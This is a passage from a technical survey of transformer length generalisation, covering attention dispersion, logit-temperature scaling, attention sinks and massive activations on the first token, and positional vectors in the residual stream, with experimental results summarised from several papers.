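In *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025) prove that, for a fixed query, the variance of softmax attention's output goes to zero as the number of tokens grows. The proof assumes that the tokens are independent draws from a finite vocabulary and that the value vectors average to zero. The authors also measured one coordinate of the first layer's attention output in Llama-3.2-1B over 100 sequences at each length. For random tokens without positional encoding, the standard deviation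 fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$, as expected for uniform attention. It also fell clearly for ordinary sentences with positional encoding.

The tokens of ordinary text aren't independent, which limits how far the variance can shrink. If the values of every pair of tokens have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average over all tokens approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ instead of zero as the number of tokens grows. The average over a long text about cooking would still differ from the average over a long text about law. Shrinking variance is compatible with the rise in intrinsic dimension that Lubana and colleagues measured, because outputs can vary in more directions while varying less in each.

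To test whether the shrinkage harms predictions, Li and colleagues used a one-layer, one-head model without residual connections. It learned to name the class of the highest-priority item in a set of up to 16, a task from Veličković and colleagues in which the items' order doesn't matter. They added layer normalisation after attention, which gives each output vector a standard mean and spread across its coordinates. This raised accuracy at 4,096 items from 44.2% to 49.2%. In a dictionary-lookup task, it raised accuracy at 16,384 items from 17.8% to 22.4%. Both gains are averages over 100 training runs.

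Normalisation only partly repairs the shift because it restores the size of each vector but not the differences between vectors. Suppose two short texts produce the outputs (3, 1) and (3, −1), and two texts 100 times as long produce (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1). Scaling all four vectors to length one gives about (0.95, ±0.32) for the short texts and (1.00, ±0.03) for the long ones. The second coordinate, which distinguishes the texts in each pair, is still about ten times smaller for the long texts. In the experiments, normalisation kept the mean and spread of each output more stable, but individual coordinates continued to vary less and less between inputs. Full transformers already normalise the input to each block and have many layers and heads, so the size of these gains may not carry over to them.

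### Scaling the logits with length

Since the weight depends on $g - \ln(n-1)$, one remedy is to increase the gap $g$ as $\ln n$ grows. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) compares several methods that do this. Qwen's method multiplies the logits by about $\ln n / \ln n_{\text{train}}$ when $n$ exceeds the trained length $n_{\text{train}}$. SSMax multiplies them by $s \ln n$, with a separate $s$ learned for each head.

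Suppose a model has a trained length of 1,000 tokens and runs on a million. Qwen's rule then doubles every logit. In a head with a gap of 10, the gap becomes 20, and the strongest token gets a weight of 0.998 instead of the 0.02 it would get without the rule. In a head with a gap of 5, the strongest token's weight still falls, from 0.13 at 1,000 tokens to 0.02 at a million. The weight stays at one half when the original gap is 6.9, the logarithm of 1,000. Heads with a larger gap become sharper than they were in training, and heads with a smaller gap still disperse.

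The right factor depends on how the competitors' logits are distributed. Let $N_n(t)$ be the number of tokens with logits within $t$ of the highest, including the highest itself. Hayase and Karakida prove that the critical factor grows as

$$\Lambda_n = \sup_{t>0} \frac{\ln N_n(t)}{t}.$$

If the factor is much smaller, the top two tokens get indistinguishable weights, and if it is much larger, all the weight goes to a single token. For equal competitors at gap $g$, the formula gives $\ln n / g$, which agrees with the simple derivation. If the logits are random draws from a normal distribution, the gap between the highest logit and the bulk widens as the text grows, so a factor proportional to $\sqrt{\ln n}$ is enough. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) makes the same distinction between the two cases.

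In experiments, $\ln n$ was not the best choice either. Hayase and Karakida ran Qwen-7B-Chat beyond its trained length of 8,192 tokens with a factor proportional to $(\ln n)^{\xi}$, and perplexity was lowest when $\xi$ was between 2 and 2.5. When they trained a 124-million-parameter model with a learnable factor for every position, the learned values fitted an exponent of only 0.4 to 0.5. Making the factor depend on length still seems to help. In the retrieval tests of *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), a constant factor of 1.5 extended the usable length of a hybrid model somewhat, and a factor that grew logarithmically with position extended it further.

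### Adaptive temperature

Veličković and colleagues set the temperature from the entropy of each head's weights, whereas a rule based on length treats sharp and diffuse heads alike. They fitted a polynomial that predicts the best temperature for a given entropy, and never raised the temperature above 1.

The baseline model for the highest-priority task was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, where guessing among ten classes gives 10%. Adaptive temperature raised the last two figures to 57.7% and 14.0%, which are small but statistically reliable gains. Lowering the temperature shifts attention toward the items that already have the highest logits, so it can't help much when the wrong item ranks first.

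Adding the fitted rule to the language model Gemma 2B only at test time also didn't work well on CLRS-Text, a benchmark of 30 algorithms written out as text, partly because a single number there can span several tokens. Fine-tuning the model with the rule in place improved results on nearly all 30 algorithms.

### Normalisation after attention

*Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (Zsámboki, Levi et al., 2026) studies a task in which normalisation can recover more. A model reads some tokens from a fixed set and must give equal probability to all those it hasn't seen. Suppose a head with uniform attention separates absent from present tokens by a logit margin of $C$ on inputs of one and two tokens. Under a further balance condition, the paper proves that the head has a margin of $2C/s$ at length $s$. The ranking stays correct and only the margin shrinks, because each token's contribution is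 divided by $s$. Rescaling the output can therefore restore the margin.

The experiments fit this account. Small models with some normalisation after attention generalised to longer inputs after training on sequences of only three tokens, with a vocabulary of nine tokens. Normalisation after attention also helped on nested brackets and on the highest-priority task, where it helped more as length increased. It made a difference on only one of two simpler formal languages. None of the models had more than two layers.

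### Hard selection

The most radical remedy for dispersion is to set the temperature to zero, so that only the top-scoring item gets any weight. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) shows when this is enough. In one task, based on the card game SET, a model has to decide whether any two cards on the table complete a set with a given card. Layers trained on tables of 8 cards were right on 72.0% of tables with 364 cards, and on 99.8% when the same weights were used at zero temperature. The layers had therefore learned the right ranking, and dispersion had caused most of the errors.

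On the highest-priority task, the same change did not fix an ordinary softmax network, which was right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items at zero temperature. The network's scores had errors of up to 0.6% of the priority range, depending on an item's class. These errors almost never matter among 16 items, but among thousands, the highest priorities differ by less than that. Mohsenvand calls this a failure of resolution, and sharper attention can't fix it.

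His own layer compares priorities directly, counts how many other items outrank each item, and picks the one with a count of zero. After training on sets of at most 16 items, it was right on at least 99.95% of sets of up to 16,384 items in all ten training runs. However, it needs a separate state for every pair of items, and its computation grows with the cube of the number of items. This is practical for a few hundred items but not for every token in a long document. The result comes from a preprint by a single researcher. It shows that attention-like layers can avoid dispersion, but not that a language model could use this layer throughout.

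### Does dispersion explain failures on long contexts?

Language models get worse at some tasks as the context grows, and the position of the task in the context matters. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of a long context and filled the rest with other text. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed by when the problem moved from the end to the middle of a context filled with other maths problems and their worked solutions.

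| Model | Accuracy at the end, 64K tokens | Change at 8K | Change at 32K | Change at 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94% | −86 | −84 | −94 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | −12 | −24 | −88 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | −8 | −16 | −32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 0 | +2 | +2 |

Each figure is based on 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. MiMo-v2-Flash's drop from 96% to 8% at 64K is much larger than that, and the drop grows with length, which is consistent with dispersion.

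Token count alone can't explain the collapse. When unrelated prose replaced the maths problems in the same experiment, with the number of tokens unchanged, MiMo-v2-Flash did slightly better in the middle than at the end at 64K. In the five models tested first, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end, so the models were often solving the wrong problem. Attention could still be involved, since similar problems compete strongly for it, but the cause would then be a small gap rather than a large $n$.

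DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results fit simple dispersion even less well. With unanswered maths problems as filler, it lost 32 points at 8K tokens when the problem was in the middle, but only 18 at 64K. Qwen 2.5-7B shows the clearest possible effect of length, losing 4 points at 8K and 30 at 64K even with unrelated prose as filler. But a problem in the middle of a longer text is also further from the answer, so distance could be responsible. Zhang and colleagues did not measure attention weights, and they acknowledge that their experiment doesn't identify a mechanism.

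*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for dispersion. The researchers trained a 600-million-parameter model on collections of 256 documents to identify the one that answers a query, then tested it on collections of up to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens. Positions restarted at the beginning of each document and the query was always at position 300, so larger collections introduced no new positional distances. On web search questions, the model found the right document 95.8% of the time at about 45,000 tokens and 0.2% of the time at a million.

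The right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, but the norm of the output barely changed, so tracking the norm alone would have missed the drift. Individual heads still ranked the right document first more often than the model identified it. Scaling the logits with the logarithm of the number of documents and letting some layers attend to only a few documents together raised accuracy at a million tokens from 0.2% to 20.0%.

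Even so, most of the decline occurred because larger collections contain more documents that resemble the right one, which makes the task harder for any method. A conventional retriever, which encodes each document separately and has no attention across the collection, also fell from 95.5% to 20.2% over the same range. The remedies for dispersion recovered about 20 of the 96 points the model had lost.

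## Why do the first tokens have such unusual activations?

In most transformer language models, the first token gets far more attention than its meaning justifies, and its activation is many times larger than those of other tokens. This matters in long contexts because every later token can attend to the first one, unless the software drops it to save memory.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

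An *attention sink* is a token that receives much attention whatever its meaning. It is usually the first token, which in many models is a start token, a special marker that the software puts before every text. In a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, the start token gets almost 80% of the attention, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

A *massive activation* is a coordinate of the residual stream that is far larger than the rest and occurs at only a few tokens, mostly the same ones that act as sinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites a common definition, which requires an absolute value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Which coordinates become massive depends on chance. Three versions of Pythia-410m, trained with different random seeds, had none of their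 three largest coordinates in common.

The first token's whole vector is also unusually long. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.2-3B its norm was 1.1 at the embedding, 20 after the first layer, about 593 in the middle layers and 248 after the last. In the middle layers, this is roughly 14 times the norm of later tokens. The first token's norm did not vary at all across eight prompts with the same start token.

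The first token attends only to itself, so its activation, including its norm, is the same in a ten-token prompt as in a million-token context. Even YaRN's scaling of the attention logits doesn't affect it, because a softmax over a single token always gives a weight of 1.

This constant can still make averages appear to drift. Suppose the first token has a norm of 593 and every other token has a norm of 42. The mean squared norm is about 5,300 over 100 tokens and about 1,800 over 10,000, although no token's norm has changed. Studies of drift should therefore leave out the first token or report it separately. The same imbalance can distort error measures for sparse autoencoders.

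Massive activations can produce attention sinks because normalisation preserves only the direction of each block's input, not its magnitude. If a few huge coordinates dominate the first token's vector, its direction is nearly the same in every text, and so are the keys that attention heads compute from it. A head can then learn queries that match its key for the first token, whatever the text is about.

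However, an attention sink can form before the massive activation appears. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) tracked 50 short texts through Qwen3-8B. The massive activation appeared at block 6 in all 50, but the sink formed at block 3 in 10 of them and at block 7 in the other 40. In the 10 texts where the sink formed at block 3, it can't have depended on the massive activation.

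### How a model recognises position zero

A model with a start token could simply learn to attend to that token's embedding. But models without one also form sinks at the first position, so they must have some way to recognise it. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, trace how this happens in the Llama models when the start token is missing:

1. At position 0, every head gives the token a weight of 1 on itself, so it outputs that token's value vector unmixed.
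2. At later positions, a head averages the value vectors of several tokens. Their differences partly cancel, which makes the output shorter and its direction less consistent.
3. The feedforward blocks in the first two layers respond to this difference by adding a large vector with a fixed direction at position 0.
4. The added vector swamps the token's original content. From the third layer on, the first token looks almost the same in every text, and heads throughout the model can attend to it.

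A simple model of the second step assumes that all value vectors have length one and the same cosine $\alpha$ with a shared direction, and are otherwise random. If a head gives them the weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of its output $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert c\rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2 .$$

At position 0, the sum and the squared length are both 1. With even attention over $n$ tokens, the sum is $1/n$, so the squared length falls towards $\alpha^2$. The same averaging shrinks the variance of attention outputs in long contexts, but most of its effect on length comes within the first few dozen tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the norm of the first layer's attention output fell from 0.87 at position 0 to 0.66 at position 8 and 0.59 at position 64.

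Norm alone seems too weak a cue to identify position 0. It was still 0.82 at position 1 in the same model, and in Llama-3.2-1B the norms at the first two positions differed by only 1% (1.04 and 1.03). The feedforward blocks probably also rely on direction, which is more consistent.

The table shows the percentage of heads that gave the first position more than 30% of their attention, with and without the start token.

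| Model | All layers, with | All layers, without | From the third layer, with | From the third layer, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94 | 89 | 95 | 95 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96 | 90 | 97 | 97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90 | 79 | 92 | 91 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87 | 2 | 88 | 2 |

In the Llama models, removing the start token affects only the first two layers. In Mistral, removing it makes the sink disappear almost completely. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention, because the first token is outside the window for most of a long training text.

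The composition of the training data might be a better explanation. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with full attention and a start token at the beginning of every training sequence. When the start token was missing at test time, these models also lost their sink, and their loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. In models trained without a fixed start token, whatever token came first became the sink. A model may therefore learn to recognise position 0 only if other tokens often appeared there during training, as they did for Llama-2. Most of its training sequences began with an arbitrary token, according to *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023).

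One result conflicts with this picture. When Ruscio and colleagues replaced the start token of Llama-3.2-1B with a random uncommon token, the sink at position 0 nearly disappeared. They conclude that sinks follow the token and not the position. But when they moved the start token to position 8, the head that attended most to position 0 still gave it 59% of its attention on average. The corresponding figure for the start token was 92%, though the two figures may come from different heads and layers, and they cover different sets of later tokens. Position therefore seems to matter too, and it is unclear why the random token had such a strong effect.

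### A source of absolute position

With RoPE, the logit between a given query and key depends only on the distance between them. Models can still tell absolute positions apart, and Ruscio and colleagues identify two sources of this information.

First, the softmax denominator gains a term with every token, so a token five places back gets less weight at position 100 than at position 10, even if its logit is the same.

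The second source is the residual stream, where the first token's constant activation can serve as a reference. Suppose a head gives every token the same logit except the first, whose logit is 7 higher. At position $t$, the first token then gets a weight of $e^7/(e^7+t)$, which is 0.92 at position 100, 0.52 at position 1,000 and 0.10 at position 10,000. The head's output contains the first token's value vector in the same proportion. Later layers can estimate the absolute position from how much of this vector is present, and use the estimate in their own queries and keys.

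The researchers measured how much of the variance in attention logits is explained by absolute position after accounting for distance. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share was 30% for the first five query positions, but only 0.3% for positions 200 to 255. When they removed the causal mask, so that every query had the same number of terms in its denominator, the share for the first five positions fell to about 11%. Replacing the start token's embedding with a random token's embedding removed 40% of this remaining share, which is fairly good evidence that the first token supplies some of the position signal.

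The split between the two sources is less certain. The paper defines its measure on logits, which don't include the denominator, and a model trained with a causal mask may behave oddly when the mask is removed. The main measurements used texts of only 256 tokens, so they don't show whether the first token supplies useful position information thousands of tokens later.

In models without a start token, the first token of a prompt can measurably affect later activations. Ruscio and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-3B 300 prompts that differed only in their first token. In one head, that token's identity explained 91% of the variance along the main direction of variation in the head's output at position 64. This variation could be small compared with the rest of the output, but it is still safer to keep the first token the same when comparing activations from short and long prompts in such a model.

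### What happens when the first tokens are dropped?

To generate text efficiently, a model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens. The cache grows with every token, so a chatbot that runs for days would run out of memory. Keeping only a window of recent tokens limits the cache's size, but Xiao and colleagues showed in 2023 that most models break as soon as the first tokens leave the window.

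"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" reports tests of Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book, with a cache that held 1,024 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held only the most recent tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent ones. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered.

The collapse makes sense given how much attention the first tokens normally get. If a sink takes 80% of a head's attention weight, removing it multiplies the weight on every other token by five. A head that normally adds little to the residual stream then adds a much larger average of recent tokens. This happens in many heads at once, so later layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, even though every remaining token is ordinary text.

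Removing the first tokens raised perplexity from about 12 to 18 in Falcon-7B, but from under 10 to about 3,400 in Llama-2-7B. Keeping one first token brought Llama-2-7B's perplexity down to 11.9, and keeping four brought it to 9.6, a full recovery. Xiao and colleagues suspected that models spread the sink over several tokens because their training texts lacked a consistent first token. To test this, they trained a 160-million-parameter model with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text, and found that keeping that one token was enough.

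StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and a recent window, much like LM-Infinite. It also numbers tokens by their place in the cache, so the distance between two tokens can't exceed the cache size. For example, if the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8, they get positions 0 to 6, and the next token gets position 7. Perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens.

As with LM-Infinite's basic form, the model can't attend to text it has dropped. If a name appeared only in that text, the model loses it, apart from any traces in the cached states of later tokens. Perplexity still recovers because recent text is enough to predict most words. Stable perplexity on a long stream is therefore no evidence that the model retains the stream's earlier content.

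### What are sinks for?

One explanation is that the sink lets a head contribute very little when no token is relevant. The head's attention weights must still sum to one, but if most of the weight goes to a token with a very small value vector, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. In their example, the start token's value vector was the shortest and the apostrophe's was the longest.

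A training experiment by Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, also supports this account. They trained small models to find a value in a sequence of 96 tokens. The first token received 31.6% of the attention on average when the models had to predict every token, but 4.9% when they had to predict only the answer. If sinks exist for heads with nothing useful to read, they should be weaker when the model doesn't have to make predictions at positions where this happens. But the models trained only on answers also had much less to learn from, and both versions found the right value only about a third of the time, compared with a quarter for picking a value from the text at random.

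Barbero and colleagues favour a different explanation, that sinks limit *over-mixing*. Every attention layer averages information from different tokens, and repeated averaging can make their activations too similar to be useful. Attending to the first token limits this mixing because no later token can influence it. If each head gives the first token 80% of its attention weight, only a fifth is left to pass information between the other tokens. A path through attention in three successive layers then carries at most about 1/125 of what it could without the sink. Deeper models and longer contexts mix more, so they should need stronger sinks.

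The paper gives three pieces of evidence for this:

- Changing a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", affected the activations of other tokens much more when the start token was missing.
- Models of about 120 million parameters formed almost no sinks when trained on sequences of 128 tokens, and more of them when trained on longer sequences, even though every model saw the same total number of tokens.
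- The share of heads that gave the start token at least 80% of their attention was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

The word-change experiment is hard to interpret, because removing the start token may make the model malfunction, as it did in the small models trained with a fixed start token. The trend with training length also fits the resting-place account, because an idle head has more tokens to ignore in a longer text and so needs a stronger sink to stay idle. Long contexts aren't necessary for sinks, since the models of Rizwan and colleagues formed them with sequences of 96 tokens.

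The two accounts are largely compatible, since a head with little output also mixes less information between tokens. They differ on whether long contexts create a need for sinks beyond giving such heads somewhere to attend. The best evidence so far is that models can do without sinks if they have another way to keep a head's output small. *Gated attention* does this by multiplying each head's output by a learned factor that can be close to zero. But Peng and colleagues used two training changes that make the sink form earlier, and their models improved about as much as with gating. Keeping a head's output small when needed therefore seems to matter more than how a model does it.

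Neither account explains why the first token's activation has to be so large. One proposal is that a large activation limits the gradients that reach the token during training. Many later tokens attend to the first one, so gradients from all of them accumulate there, and normalisation divides these gradients by the size of the activation. McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time and found that the gradient changed in inverse proportion to the overall size of the token's activation. They also cite an experiment in which damping the gradients by other means suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place.

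The exact size depends partly on training settings. In McClendon and colleagues' experiments, the peak size was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Four times as much weight decay would therefore roughly halve the peak.

### Do sinks change at greater lengths?

The first token's activation can't change with length, but the attention it receives can. Yang and Song cut the same 30 texts to 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens and recorded the block of Qwen3 at which a sink first formed. They counted a sink as formed when at least half of the heads gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. At 256 and 1,024 tokens, the sink formed at block 7 in all 30 texts. At 64 tokens, the median was still block 7, but the sink formed at block 3 in two texts. In a larger test at 256 tokens, it formed at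 block 7 in 499 of 500 texts.

Longer texts thus made the timing more uniform without shifting it. This doesn't hold for Qwen3.6-27B, which uses full attention in only a quarter of its layers and whose sinks appear and disappear several times across its layers. A sink formed somewhere in the model for 45 of 50 texts at 64 tokens, but for only 27 of 50 at 256 tokens. None of these tests went beyond 1,024 tokens, so they don't show what happens in contexts that are long by current standards.

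Dispersion also affects sinks. When Rizwan and colleagues tested their ordinary softmax models at 768 tokens, eight times the trained length, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% to 12.6%. Its share rose from 30 times to 97 times what an even split would give it. The absolute share probably matters more for activation drift, because an idle head adds more of the surrounding text to the residual stream as the sink loses weight.

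### Does gated attention remove sinks at a million tokens?

Nobody seems to have measured this yet, although the title of the September 2026 paper by Rizwan and colleagues suggests otherwise. Their models have about a million parameters, and their longest test used 768 tokens. They describe the question as open for a million tokens and offer only a plan to test Kimi K3, which has a context window of that length.

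At ordinary lengths, the evidence for gating is good. Rizwan and colleagues cite earlier work on a 15-billion-parameter model, in which gating reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. The gated model also scored 58.8 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 31.7 without gating. A version with one gate value shared by all heads was less effective, leaving 30.1% of the attention on the first token.

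In their own small models, gating halved the largest activations, but its effect on attention sinks was inconclusive. The average sink share fell from 31.6% to 26.1%, while ungated models that differed only in random seed ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. The gates were also still mostly open after the short training, averaging 0.69 compared with 0.12 in the large model, so the heads had not learned to switch off.

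Attention sinks will be harder to assess in Kimi K3 than in an ordinary transformer, because only 24 of its 93 layers use softmax attention. The other 69 use a recurrent state instead, so they have no attention weights to check for a sink.

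## How does the residual stream change with position?

The first token's activation is the same in every context, but later activations can change with position. Their average over many texts can shift, they can vary more or less from text to text, and their norms can grow or shrink.

### Splitting an activation into a positional vector and a remainder

Take a fixed layer and $N$ texts, and let $h_t^{(i)}$ be the activation at position $t$ in text $i$. The *positional vector* $p_t$ is the average over the texts, and the remainder $c_t^{(i)}$ is whatever that average leaves out:

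$$p_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_t^{(i)}, \qquad h_t^{(i)} = p_t + c_t^{(i)} .$$

Suppose the average activation is (2, 0) at position 10 and (5, 0) at position 1,000. If a text has the activation (6, 1) at position 1,000, subtracting the average leaves a remainder of (1, 1). With the same remainder at position 10, the activation would be (3, 1).

The remainders at each position $t$ average to zero, so the average score of a linear probe with weight vector $w$ at that position is $w \cdot p_t$. In the example, a probe that reads the first coordinate scores 3 points higher on average at position 1,000 than at position 10, whatever it is meant to detect.

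The name "positional vector" is slightly misleading. A token at position 1,000 always has 999 tokens before it, so the average can't separate the effect of position from that of the number of preceding tokens. The average also reflects whatever content is typical at that position. For example, if every text starts at the beginning of a document, early positions contain more titles.

*Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) computed these averages from about 32,000 texts, so the sampling error of each average is about 1/180 of the usual spread between texts. Most of the experiments used six versions of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The versions differed in their positional encoding and attention pattern, and each received further training on 50 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048 tokens.

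### How positional vectors form

After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct positional vectors. By the seventh layer, the vectors differed at all positions.

Attention doesn't produce this pattern automatically. Suppose the value vectors in the first layer have the same average $u$ at every position. If a head spreads its weight evenly, its average output at position $t$ is

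$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} u = u ,$$

which doesn't depend on $t$. The average moves only if the head prefers some tokens to others. The first token has nothing else to attend to, the second can choose between two tokens, and after a few dozen tokens there is nearly always a preferred one available. The average output should therefore change quickly at the start and then level off, as it did when Dong and colleagues simulated such a head on 10,000 random sequences. Feedforward blocks provide another route, because they can respond to the shrinking spread of attention outputs and turn it into a change in the average.

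To find out where later tokens get their positional information, the researchers altered the first four tokens' value vectors. They removed either the whole vectors or only each position's deviation from the mean positional vector. The table shows the resulting perplexity.

| Model | Unmodified | Values deleted | Only the deviation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama without positional encoding | 7.6 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
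| TinyLlama with RoPE | 6.1 | 12.0 | over 1,000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.7 | 16.3 | over 1,000 |
| Yi-9B | 7.1 | 8.0 | over 1,000 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 8.0 | 9.5 | 217 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the initial tokens act as anchors for the positional vectors of all later tokens. But this doesn't explain why, in the models with RoPE, deleting the initial tokens' value vectors did far less damage than removing only their deviation from the average. Attention sinks probably explain the difference. A sink gets a large share of the attention, but its value vector is often close to zero, so deleting it changes little. Removing only the deviation gives the sink an average value vector, which many heads then add to the residual stream at every position.

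Deleting the values completely is therefore the better test of anchoring. In the version without positional encoding, deleting the initial tokens' values left the positional vectors after token 256 with a cosine similarity of −0.16 to the originals. Deleting the values of tokens 4 to 256 instead left a similarity of 0.98, so the initial tokens are essential in this version. With RoPE, deleting the initial tokens' values left a similarity of 0.84 in TinyLlama, 0.75 in Llama-3-8B and 0.98 in the other two models. The RoPE models evidently have other sources of positional information.

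In a version of TinyLlama with a 512-token attention window and no positional encoding, the number of distinct positional vectors grew by about 512 with each layer. That is the farthest attention can carry positional information in one layer.

Positional vectors also affect attention. Removing them from queries and keys largely eliminated the attention sinks. The version without positional encoding also lost its tendency to attend less to distant tokens, and this tendency weakened in the RoPE version.

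### What happens to positional vectors beyond the trained length

Dong and colleagues also ran three models on texts twice as long as their trained length. The last model in the table is a TinyLlama trained from scratch without positional encoding. The similarity column shows how similar positional vectors beyond the trained length are to those within it. The last column gives the attention on the initial tokens, first within the trained length and then between 1.5 and 2 times that length.

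| Model | Trained length | Perplexity at the trained length | Perplexity at twice the length | Cosine similarity | Attention on initial tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8,192 | 6.7 | over 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.467 → 0.005 |
| Yi-9B | 4,096 | 7.1 | 103 | 0.24 | 0.68 → 0.056 |
| TinyLlama from scratch | 2,048 | 11.8 | 351 | 0.71 | 0.17 → 0.0006 |

Attention dispersion can't explain the loss of the sinks. If the logits stayed the same, four times as many tokens would only lower an attention share of 0.17 to about 0.05. The last model has no rotation angles, so its logits must have changed because its activations did.

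However, cosine similarity is a poor predictor of how much performance degrades. Yi-9B had the lowest similarity but also the lowest perplexity at twice the trained length.

Two of the six original TinyLlama versions kept a stable perplexity up to 8,192 tokens, and their positional vectors stayed close to those from the trained range. One had an 80-token attention window and no positional encoding. Information in this version can travel at most about 1,760 tokens (22 layers × 80 tokens), so every positional vector it can produce already occurs within the 2,048 tokens used in training. In the version with a 512-token window and no positional encoding, information can travel more than 11,000 tokens, so the positional vectors keep changing past the trained length. That version's perplexity on books rose from 12.9 at 2K tokens to 714 at 4K. The other stable version combined a 512-token window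 with RoPE. It may have stayed stable because RoPE made it less dependent on absolute position.

Context extension stretches the sequence of positional vectors. In the RoPE version, dynamic NTK-style scaling to 4,096 tokens moved the vector at the end of the trained length to about 2.05 times its original position. With scaling to 8,192 tokens, the factor was 3.75. An extended model thus reuses the same average vectors at later positions, and they change more slowly from token to token.

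Multiplying every attention logit by 1.2 had a similar effect in the version without positional encoding, stretching the sequence by a factor of 2.56. Multiplying only the logits between the initial tokens and the others still stretched it by a factor of 2.38, so most of the stretching depends on the initial tokens.

### Does replacing the positional vectors restore the model?

So far, the positional vectors could be a symptom of the failure and not a cause. Dong and colleagues tested this by changing them directly. They stretched the trained sequence of positional vectors by interpolation to get a new vector $\hat{p}_t$ for each position, and replaced each activation with

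$$\hat{h}_t = h_t - p_t + \alpha\,\hat{p}_t ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant close to 1. They did this in the fourth layer only and left the first four tokens unchanged.

At 4K tokens, this replacement lowered the perplexity of the version without positional encoding from over 1,000 to 15.6. It left the remainders in that layer unchanged, so the shift in the average must have caused much of the failure. Within the trained length, the replacement raised perplexity slightly, from 11.9 to 13.5.

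Extending the context further worked less well. With settings chosen for 8K tokens, perplexity was 73.8 at 8K and 28.2 at 2K. Scaling the attention logits by 1.3 instead gave 46.6 at 8K and 32.1 at 2K. The researchers tried the replacement only on models they had trained themselves without positional encoding, so the results don't show how much of Llama-3-8B's failure comes from positional vectors and how much from unseen rotation angles.

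### Non-stationarity within the trained length

A sequence of activations is *stationary* if its statistics are the same everywhere. Given a stretch of 100 activations from a stationary sequence, you couldn't tell whether it began at position 200 or 2,000. Activation drift makes a sequence non-stationary by definition. But a sequence can also be non-stationary without drift, if the distribution of activations is the same at every position while the relationship between neighbouring activations changes.

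In *Priors in Time*, Lubana and colleagues tested for both kinds of change, mainly in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on texts from the Pile, a large public collection. They estimated intrinsic dimension with a U-statistic, which averages over small groups of samples. The rise in intrinsic dimension with position is a form of activation drift. To measure autocorrelation, they compared the activation at position $t$ with the one $\tau$ tokens earlier. In a stationary sequence, the result depends only on the lag $\tau$.

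In the language models, the autocorrelation at a given lag also depended on position. It hardly did in the artificial stationary signal, so the method itself doesn't produce this dependence.

Even 500 random directions would capture some of an activation's variance, so the finding that 500 preceding activations account for up to 80% should be compared with that baseline. For a vector with no preferred direction, 500 random directions would capture about 22% in Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 coordinates, and about 12% in Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096. The measured figure is much higher, but activations do have preferred directions, and some of the overlap may come from components common to nearly all activations.

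Both models were trained on contexts much longer than 500 tokens (about 8,000 for Gemma-2-2B and 128,000 for Llama-3.1-8B), so unseen positions can't explain the non-stationarity at this scale. The number of tokens, their content, or both could explain it, because longer texts usually contain more information. The results don't show whether the dimension is still rising at 10,000 or 100,000 tokens. *Priors in Time* also proposes a feature extraction method that accounts for the changing statistics.

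### Norms of prompt tokens and generated tokens

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured activation norms in seven models on ten collections of text, including news, code and scientific papers. The table shows the coefficient of variation of the norms (standard deviation divided by mean) for four of the models, three quarters of the way through their layers.

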